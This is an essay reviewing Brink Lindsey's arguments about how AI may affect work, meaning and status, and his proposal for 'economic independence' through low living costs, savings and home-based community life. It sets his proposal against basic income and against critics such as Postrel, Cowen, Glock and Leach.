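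Postrel agrees that AI will get rid of some low-value office work, such as sending journalists endless press releases, and Lindsey said he would not miss it. She expects people to move into work that requires their physical presence, and she thinks AI will help some people outside professional careers. One of her nephews makes high-end furniture and uses AI to run the business. At a music conference, a Grammy-winning producer said that people at Princeton were worried about the new tools while urban musicians were embracing them. These are only anecdotes, but they fit Autor's hope better than Lindsey's bet. They are less comforting for a forty-five-year-old accountant, who might find physical work at a decent wage and still feel that they had lost status.

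### What AI had done to work by late 2026

AI can now do far more paid work than it could when Lindsey wrote *What are humans for?*. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested AI agents on real freelance projects and counted how often their work was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, about twice the score of Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 5.5.

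AI's effect on the economy is much harder to find. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". James Pethokoukis (2026) says in *Business Is Still Trying to Figure Out AI* that companies are still learning how to make the technology productive, as they had to with earlier inventions.

One reason for the gap is that a freelance project comes with a brief and a finished product to aim at, whereas an employee also has to work out what needs doing and answer for the result. Lindsey discussed this difference between eliminating tasks and eliminating jobs when he interviewed the MIT researcher Andrew McAfee in March, and they also talked about how much trial and error it takes to spread a new technology. Another reason is that a 41 per cent success rate still means failing on most projects, so a client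 who can't tell the good work from the bad has to pay somebody to check it.

Lindsey's argument is about the price of labour, though, so the worrying benchmark matters more to it than the reassuring productivity figures. A client who could get a machine to do the job cheaply will offer a freelancer less, even if the freelancer ends up doing the work. Wages in some occupations could fall well before national productivity visibly rises.

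There are some early signs of harm. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen (2025) used American payroll records to study the occupations most exposed to AI. They found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed work, while employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. This roughly fits the idea that AI can replace what people learn in college more easily than what they learn on the job, though a weak market for new graduates can have other causes.

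Individual stories are harder to interpret. Quartz (2026) describes Kimberly Harrington, a copywriter who worked for Apple, Netflix and Nike over two decades and now says she will take anything, but her case alone can't show how much AI contributed to her situation. A worker quoted in The New Republic's *For White-Collar Workers, AI Also Stands for “Apocalyptic Insecurity”* still has her job, building automated processes that she fears will replace her. She says that half the time it feels like "just AIs talking to each other". She has lost the sense of being needed before losing any pay. Employment statistics would not show this part of Lindsey's diagnosis.

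Lindsey (2026) calls the speed of AI progress "a major unknown" in *AI "psychology," with Jack Lindsey*, whose guest is his son, the leader of an Anthropic team that studies how language models think. The scenario in which professionals lose their position depends heavily on that speed. One benchmark score rose from 2.5 to 41.3 per cent in thirteen months, which makes the scenario a good deal more plausible than it was when Lindsey's book came out.

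### Making or buying a life

People who keep their jobs will still have to decide how much of their lives to hand over to machines. Lindsey compares this to a company's make-or-buy decision. Buying a component is often cheaper today, but a company that makes its own may learn things that bring in profits later. Similarly, someone who gives a task to a machine saves effort but may lose an ability. Lindsey thinks much of what is best in life depends on abilities that take long and patient work to develop. He fears that if people always choose convenience, they will end up like the humans in the film *WALL-E*, who are fat and idle because machines do everything for them.

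Lindsey thinks people began making these choices long before ChatGPT. He borrows from an *Economist* essay by Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, who describe markets and bureaucracies as older systems that, like AI, process information on a vast and impersonal scale. Modern people have handed a great deal over to these systems, always to free up time for what matters. In Lindsey's view, they let their friendships, bodies and attention deteriorate in the process, so slowly that they hardly noticed, but with AI the same trade-off comes suddenly enough to notice.

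In an experiment reported in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2024) had nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students practise mathematics with or without GPT-4. Students with an ordinary chatbot solved 48 per cent more of the practice problems correctly than those without GPT-4, but did 17 per cent worse in a later exam that nobody could use it for. A version that gave hints and held back the answers helped even more during practice and largely avoided the harm afterwards. So the loss comes from letting the machine do the part of the work that teaches you something, which users or designers can avoid if they want to.

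That also suggests a limit to Lindsey's comparison. Outsourcing a task does damage only when practicing it builds something a person will want later, as writing an essay does. Wringing out sheets mostly builds nothing of the kind, and nobody misses the abilities they lost to the washing machine. Postrel also points out that boiling laundry on the stove leaves people much less time for anything meaningful.

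AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* gives the same advice, based on a more hopeful forecast. People who expect AI to replace all human work within a few years have reason to make money quickly, before their skills become worthless, while those who expect it to amplify what people can do have reason to build skills now. Lindsey's case for effort doesn't depend on the hopeful forecast, because he values abilities for the life they make possible as well as for the wages they earn. But employees often have less choice than his comparison implies, since someone who writes every report without AI to stay in practice may lose their job to a colleague who uses it.

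### What people are for

If machines could do everything better, people would need some other reason to do things themselves. Lindsey looks for that reason in human nature. Unlike machines, people are living creatures, and unusually social ones, who need intimacy and a group to belong to. They are also competitive and curious. He concludes that their first purpose is "making and taking care of other human beings and enjoying their company". Another is to explore and try to understand the world, and to use what they learn for human ends. He hopes they will also look after other species and eventually carry life beyond the Earth.

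Lindsey sensibly admits that nobody can resolve such questions definitively, and calls the answers "statements of faith" that reflect our deepest values. He therefore cannot show that someone who sees no point in settling other planets is mistaken. His first answer needs less faith than the rest, since hardly anyone denies that looking after children and friends is worthwhile.

Caring for people is also the part that AI threatens least. A machine might give a sick man better advice than his daughter, but he wants her to visit because she is his daughter. Exploring is more vulnerable, because once a machine has discovered something, no person can be the first to discover it. In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, the philosopher Harvey Lederman considers the fear that AI will make all the available discoveries and so make a life of discovery impossible. He concludes that being first matters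 less than the joy and understanding people get from a discovery, or the problem it solves. Lindsey's view is consistent with this, since he says that machines may take our understanding further and that the point is to enrich human experience.

The answer preserves the pleasure of finding things out, but it does not make people needed, and Lindsey says being needed is what industrial workers lost. A person who works through a proof that a machine found last year may understand it perfectly, but nobody was relying on them for the result.

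Scripter's *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?* (2026) describes a common reply to worries about AI and meaning, that people can find the goods of work elsewhere, often in better activities. Asterisk's *After Work, We'll Have Each Other* looks at what that might involve. It says that before industrialisation people had little sense that work was meaningful in itself, and were defined by their place in a dense social world. Some forecasters expect a return to this, and the essay says, "I am afraid they're right." The unease is reasonable because a job gives shy or awkward people a recognised place that doesn't depend on charm, and they could do badly in a society where standing comes only from relationships.

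### Too little meaning, or too much

The economist Tyler Cowen, in *Human life in a post-AGI world*, expects nearly the opposite problem. He says the stakes will be so high for the foreseeable future that people will have to ask "how do I deal with all the meaning my life will have?", and he expects them to find it exhausting. He doesn't expect mass unemployment, partly because many jobs will still require humans and partly because of comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. The stronger party gains by concentrating on the work where its lead is greatest and leaving the rest to the other.

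Comparative advantage implies that people will have something to offer, but not that their pay will exceed the social minimum. Horses also had a comparative advantage in something, so the principle does not answer the argument about them. Cowen's other reason is better, which is that people may still want human nurses, teachers and musicians whatever machines can do. He also expects total leisure to rise, so he and Lindsey disagree less about the future of work than about how it will feel.

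Cowen is probably right that high stakes give meaning to people who take part in the change, such as those who build AI, govern it or start companies with it. It is less clear that they do so for everybody else, because people can live through momentous events as spectators. Lindsey complains that in modern work, most people already feel like spectators of progress.

Postrel doubts that most people are worried about meaning. Lindsey suggested to her that Americans are gloomy about AI because they have no idea what they would do without jobs, and that they fear becoming "demotivated zombies" even with a basic income. She answered that intellectuals have this fear, while everyone else worries about the mortgage, tuition and medical bills. Lindsey's February essay partly supports her, since he says there that elites who feel existential dread about AI are confusing their own status with the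 meaning of existence. If so, the dread is better evidence about elites than about what the public would feel, and for most people the first danger of AI is a return of Keynes's economic problem. They would face the permanent problem only if someone made sure they still had an income.

### Whether anyone should rank ways of life

Lindsey's argument depends on the claim that some uses of freedom are better than others. In *The progress movement needs a better theory of progress* (April 2026), he criticizes techno-optimists such as the investor Marc Andreessen for thinking only about better means and ignoring the choice of ends. In his view, they therefore cannot explain what is wrong with the world of *WALL-E*, where the technology works well. He blames this neglect of ends partly on their libertarian instincts and comfortable social position, and partly on liberal neutrality, the principle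 that the state should not rank its citizens' ways of life.

Geoffrey Manne, president of the International Center for Law & Economics, objected, and Lindsey replied in June with an essay titled *The limits of liberal neutrality*. The case for neutrality is strong wherever officials would have to enforce the ranking. Citizens disagree deeply about religion, family and ambition, and Lindsey calls his own answer a matter of faith. A government that rewarded people for living by his answer would impose that faith on those who don't share it.

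But neutrality applies to governments, and Lindsey mostly asks for a change in what people admire and expect of one another. A writer can say, without involving the state, that raising children is a better use of a life than watching videos. Governments also can't avoid favouring some ways of life over others, whatever officials intend. A public school has to decide whether pupils may let AI write their essays, and a legislature that sets a social minimum has to decide whether to pay it to people who could work but would rather not.

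## Lindsey's proposal: needing a job for only part of life

Lindsey would rather not have legislatures support most of the population. In *Back to the future*, Lindsey (2025) rejects two common pictures of life after mass employment. In the one he calls "bang", AI and robots eliminate most jobs and leave people without an income. In "whimper", a universal basic income (a regular state payment to everyone, with no work required) replaces lost wages, and people with nothing they need to do sink into idleness. His alternative is "economic independence", in which people need paid employment for only part of their lives because living costs are low and they have savings.

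### Lincoln's "free labor"

Many Americans of the founding era considered wage work a kind of unfreedom, because a hired man depended on his master's will. Thomas Jefferson's ideal was a farmer who depended only on his own soil and industry. The Republican Party of the 1850s softened this view, accepting wage work because it was temporary and because a hired man, unlike a slave, could quit. Abraham Lincoln described a penniless beginner who works for wages for a while, saves enough to buy tools or land, then works for himself and eventually hires another beginner.

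The Homestead Act of 1862 gave away western land, partly to draw poor workers out of the cities. But speculators and companies exploited its loopholes, and only about a quarter of the land went to homesteaders. Most of the urban poor didn't know how to farm and couldn't afford the equipment. Meanwhile, industry needed huge numbers of employees. The Knights of Labor, the largest American labour organisation of the century, wanted to replace the wage system with worker-owned cooperatives, but these could rarely compete with companies that had outside investors. By the 1890s the main unions had settled for better pay and conditions.

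Lindsey thinks industrial workers made a hard but good bargain when they gave up independence at work to escape poverty. He argues that the bargain is no longer a good one, because most people still spend their working days under someone else's orders, while higher incomes now add little to their lives. He thinks Lincoln's ideal of "free labor" came too early, but that a rich society could afford it.

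Lincoln's ideal also had a harsh side. If a man stayed a hired labourer all his life, Lincoln blamed the man's dependent nature, improvidence, folly or unusual bad luck, not the system. In Lindsey's version, savings take the place of land, and how much people can save depends heavily on wages and rents they don't control.

### Making life cheap

Lindsey therefore begins with the cost of living. He builds on the abundance movement in American politics, which aims to increase the supply of housing, energy and transport by removing obstacles. Zoning keeps homes scarce, permit rules delay clean energy, and American public agencies pay several times as much per mile of road or track as those in other rich countries. Lindsey would add health care to the movement's agenda.

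Lindsey argues in his Niskanen Center essay that the movement has interested policy experts but needs a bigger promise to win a mass following, because most people don't value new technology for its own sake. He suggests promising "a big and ongoing increase in the ranks of the independently wealthy". If the basics were cheap enough, many people could retire in their thirties or forties, and others could work part-time or take jobs only now and then. He told Kabaservice that some might choose Keynes's fifteen-hour week.

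Housing is the largest expense for most families, and Rushton points out that homeowners don't want it to get cheaper. In his progressive college town, everyone agrees in public that something should be done about the housing crisis, but not if it lowers the value of their own house. According to Rushton, Lindsey's answer is to find new places to build and to make sure that lower incomes keep growing. New towns avoid a fight with existing owners but help only people willing to move there.

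In Lindsey's account of stagnation, people with something to lose organise to block change. This suggests that homeowners will usually manage to block new housing where demand is highest. But reformers can offer homeowners a benefit, since an owner allowed to build four flats in place of one house can gain even if each home gets cheaper.

### How many years of work it would take

How soon someone could stop working depends mainly on the share of their income they spend. The figures in this example are invented and are not Lindsey's. Suppose a worker earns Y a year after tax, spends C and invests the rest at a return of r after inflation. To live off the returns without ever touching the capital, the worker needs savings of C/r. Saving Y − C a year builds up (Y − C) × ((1 + r)^n − 1)/r after n years. Setting the two amounts equal gives the number of years:

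n = ln(Y/(Y − C)) / ln(1 + r)

With a return of 4 per cent, the results are:

| Income | Spending | Savings needed | Years of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $40,000 | $1,000,000 | 41 |
| $50,000 | $25,000 | $625,000 | 18 |
| $50,000 | $12,500 | $312,500 | 7 |
| $20,000 | $12,500 | $312,500 | 25 |
| $12,500 | $12,500 | $312,500 | never |

Someone who starts work at 22 and spends half their income could stop at 40, so retirement in one's thirties or forties is arithmetically possible. But Americans have lately saved only about 5 per cent of their disposable income, and at that rate saving enough to retire would take 76 years. Cheaper housing would help only if people saved the difference, and over the past century they have spent most of their gains. Lindsey also hopes that people will have more children, which would raise their spending just when they are trying to save.

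The last two rows show what AI could do to the plan. If it cuts the worker's income from $50,000 to $20,000, the worker needs 25 years of work instead of seven, and if income falls to the level of spending, the worker can never stop. The number of years depends only on the ratio of spending to income, so it would stay the same if the cost of living fell as fast as wages. With an income of $20,000 and spending of $5,000, the worker would again need seven years. But wages could easily fall first. AI can do a copywriter's work without making the copywriter's flat cheaper, because rents depend on land and planning rules as well as on technology.

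The plan therefore depends on a period of good wages before AI removes them. Young people need that period most, and their jobs already show the first signs of harm. A fifty-year-old with a portfolio might even gain if AI raises the return on capital, but Lincoln's beginner has to find a first job before he can save anything.

Lindsey says that people in his future would choose to "graduate" from employment rather than be forced out by machines. Rushton doubts they would get the choice, since AI might cut working hours whether people want it or not. Savings can't solve that problem for someone who has none. In a footnote, Lindsey accepts one-time grants of capital and wage subsidies for low-paid workers. A grant of $100,000 at the start would cut the 25 years in the example to 14. Even the worker who can save nothing would reach the same goal in 29 years by leaving the grant to grow. If AI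 does push wages down, these grants would have to be central to the plan.

### Bringing work home

Early retirement alone would risk the idleness that Lindsey fears, so he also wants people to have useful things to do. They would look after small children, teach older ones, care for their parents and produce some of their own food, power and housing, at home or with their neighbours. This would restore some of the practical functions that families and neighbours have lost. He compares these people to Lincoln's farmers and shopkeepers, except that they would run their own households and neighbourhoods instead of farms and shops.

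Lindsey's first steps are modest. He estimates that 15 to 20 per cent of workers are based at home, up from a low of around 2 per cent, and wants cities to drop zoning rules that stop people running businesses from home. People who don't need to live near an office could live near friends and relatives and share care of children and parents with them. Later, robots and AI could help with care, teaching and building, and indoor farms and small nuclear reactors could supply food and power.

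Lindsey's proposal in *Rebalancing capitalism* (2023) is much more ambitious. He imagines "pioneer communities" of a few dozen to a few thousand people, which after a few decades would include more than a tenth of all households. A new Homestead Act would give these communities free or cheap land, infrastructure and equipment, and in return residents would try out new technologies and share what they learned. They would meet most of their basic needs themselves and do paid work to afford extras. Lindsey told Kabaservice that he has in mind "highly automated luxury localism".

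Rushton supports experiments in living but warns that frontier communities can turn out very badly, and that many people would like to rule one as a dictator. Lindsey's plan increases this danger because he wants the communities to experiment with how they govern themselves as well as how they farm. Rushton thinks people can find closer ties in the towns they already have.

Large-scale capitalism would continue alongside all this, making the cars, phones and robots and employing people who find their work absorbing. It would also have to pay the returns that everyone else lived on. If many people saved half their income and retired at forty, there would be more capital to invest and fewer workers to use it, so returns might fall. If returns were 2 per cent instead of 4, the worker who spends half of their income would need to work for 35 years before retiring, rather than 18. Widespread early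 retirement therefore requires machines productive enough to keep returns up, and such machines could also push wages down.

*Are We Prometheans?*, a review in Liberal Currents, makes a related objection about demand for labour. If demand is high, people who stay at home give up good money, and if it is low, they have trouble saving. The review notes that Lindsey relies on "threshold earners", Tyler Cowen's term for people who want to earn a certain amount and no more. It predicts that most of those at home would be women, who would then depend on their husbands instead of an employer. Lincoln's ideal had the same flaw, since his independent man worked alongside a wife who owned little of her own. Each partner could avoid this dependence by saving in their own name before leaving work, but then two people would have to reach the target instead of one.

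Lindsey expects those who keep their jobs to benefit too. He describes the move out of paid work as a "slow-motion general strike" that would force employers to offer better terms. But a strike works only if employers need the strikers. In the same essay, he calls ordinary workers "superfluous" to the modern economy, and if AI makes that true, their leaving would give no one any leverage.

### The argument over a basic income

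A basic income would reach people who have no wages to save from. Lindsey (2023), in *Economic independence vs the alternatives*, agrees with much of its purpose and would like to see some country try it, but he objects that it supplies money without skills, friends or standing in a community. He likes the rival proposals no better, because he thinks a government jobs guarantee would be impossible to run well if nobody could be turned away or fired, and that wage subsidies, though useful for a while, would preserve bad jobs.

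By 2025 he had made freedom central to the argument. Someone who lives on a basic income no longer depends on an employer but depends completely on the government. A government short of money could cut the payment, and one with modern surveillance could use the payment to control people. The first fear has some support from Alaska, which pays residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend by about half to help close a budget gap.

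The best reply is that this dependence already exists and mostly works. Bruenig (2026), in *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state*, argues that societies already know how to deal with economic insecurity, and that more productive technology makes the solutions easier to carry out. At any time, most Americans have no job, because they are children, pensioners, carers or otherwise out of work, and the welfare state helps support them. Around fifty million retired workers receive Social Security, and few would say it makes them less free. Their votes make the programme very hard to cut, and a payment to everyone would have even more defenders.

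Savers also depend on the government, which can tax their wealth or let inflation destroy it. Lindsey still has a point, because seizing millions of private accounts is harder than reducing a payment. But this protection comes from owning the asset, however the owner got it. At a return of 4 per cent, a grant of $312,500 yields as much as a basic income of $12,500 a year, and the recipient owns the capital. An essay in Cato Unbound, a magazine published by Lindsey's former employer, defines a basic income guarantee broadly enough to include one-time grants of this kind. Lindsey's argument about freedom is therefore a good reason to prefer grants of capital to monthly cheques, but not to insist that people save the money out of their wages.

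The public debate has moved in this direction. Sperling (2026) reports in *On AI* that politicians increasingly favour an "AI dividend", which some versions would fund from a national investment fund like Alaska's. Sperling, a former economic adviser to Presidents Clinton and Obama, objects that adopting a basic income means accepting permanent joblessness, and wants the government to aim for full employment instead. Lindsey shares Sperling's worry about purpose but doubts that most jobs provide much of it.

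His fear of idleness has only limited support so far. In an American trial that Eva Vivalt and colleagues reported in 2024, people on low incomes who received $1,000 a month for three years worked a little over an hour less per week than a comparison group. Most of them did not stop working, though a permanent payment large enough to live on could have a bigger effect. But their leisure time increased more than any other use of their time, so the money didn't revive care and community either. Lindsey's savers could also fill their time with leisure, since someone who retires at 35 on a portfolio is as free to watch television as someone on a basic income. If shared work with neighbours is the cure, it would help both groups.

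### Why so few people live this way already

In his Wall Street Journal piece *‘The Permanent Problem’ Review*, Judge Glock (2026), director of research at the Manhattan Institute, asks what is stopping people from living as Lindsey proposes. He argues that capitalism doesn't forbid community gardens and that anyone may move into shared housing, yet he sees little sign of Lindsey's own circle doing so. He suggests the simplest explanation is that these things suit some people and not others. He calls the whole vision "drearier and less-plausible" than Lindsey admits.

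In *The need for a counterculture*, Lindsey (2023) says that such a way of life will "not arise without strong structural support", because the pull of specialising and buying everything else is too strong. He knows that nearly all the communes of the 1960s and 1970s dissolved. He told Kabaservice that people who put family and friends before income have to "swim against the economic tide", and that only a small group can afford to. He made that choice himself when he left a law firm for a think tank.

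Part of Lindsey's argument is convincing. A household can't easily share childcare with neighbours who are all at work, so each family's choice depends on what others choose. Zoning often prevents people from running a business at home. When the pandemic made remote work possible for millions of people, many refused to give it up, which suggests that they had already wanted it but lacked the opportunity.

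Growing vegetables and building houses are harder to defend in this way. Few people with money and free time choose to do much of either. Retired people have the economic independence that Lindsey wants for everyone, and Americans over 65 watch television for more than four hours a day on average. They are an imperfect test, because many are in poor health and live far from their grandchildren. Plenty do look after family or volunteer, but time and a secure income have not been enough to produce the active communities he describes.

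Glock also argues that building one's own home would make housing far more expensive, and that the builder would still have to buy the nails, wiring and heating system. The reason is the division of labor, and Lindsey himself cites Adam Smith's pin factory, where ten workers together made 48,000 pins a day, while one man working alone could not have made twenty. Robots might narrow that gap, but they would also make factory goods cheaper. Home production makes most sense where doing it yourself is part of the value, as with raising a child or cooking for friends, so Lindsey's plan is much more convincing for care than for manufacturing.

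### Whether the cure has to be spiritual

In *‘The Permanent Problem’ by Brink Lindsey*, a review for the British Centre for Enterprise, Markets and Ethics (CEME), the economist Graeme Leach rejects the plan because he thinks the root of the trouble is spiritual. He argues that people have a "God-shaped hole" in their lives that neither wealth nor secular flourishing can fill, so rearranging work and housing is an external solution to an internal problem. He also blames the state more than capitalism for weakening communities, and thinks Lindsey underestimates how far the state must shrink for growth to recover.

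An unbeliever has no reason to accept the theology, and Denmark and Finland, among the least religious countries, regularly come near the top in surveys of life satisfaction. But Leach has identified a practical weakness in Lindsey's proposal. People in Lindsey's communities would have to give up comforts and rely on their neighbours for years, and religion has been unusually good at getting people to do that. The anthropologist Richard Sosis found that religious communes in nineteenth-century America lasted longer than secular ones. Lindsey would welcome religious groups, and expects people who see family life as a sacred duty to found some of the communities. For everybody else he hopes pride in self-reliance will be enough, though it did not keep the secular communes of the 1960s together.
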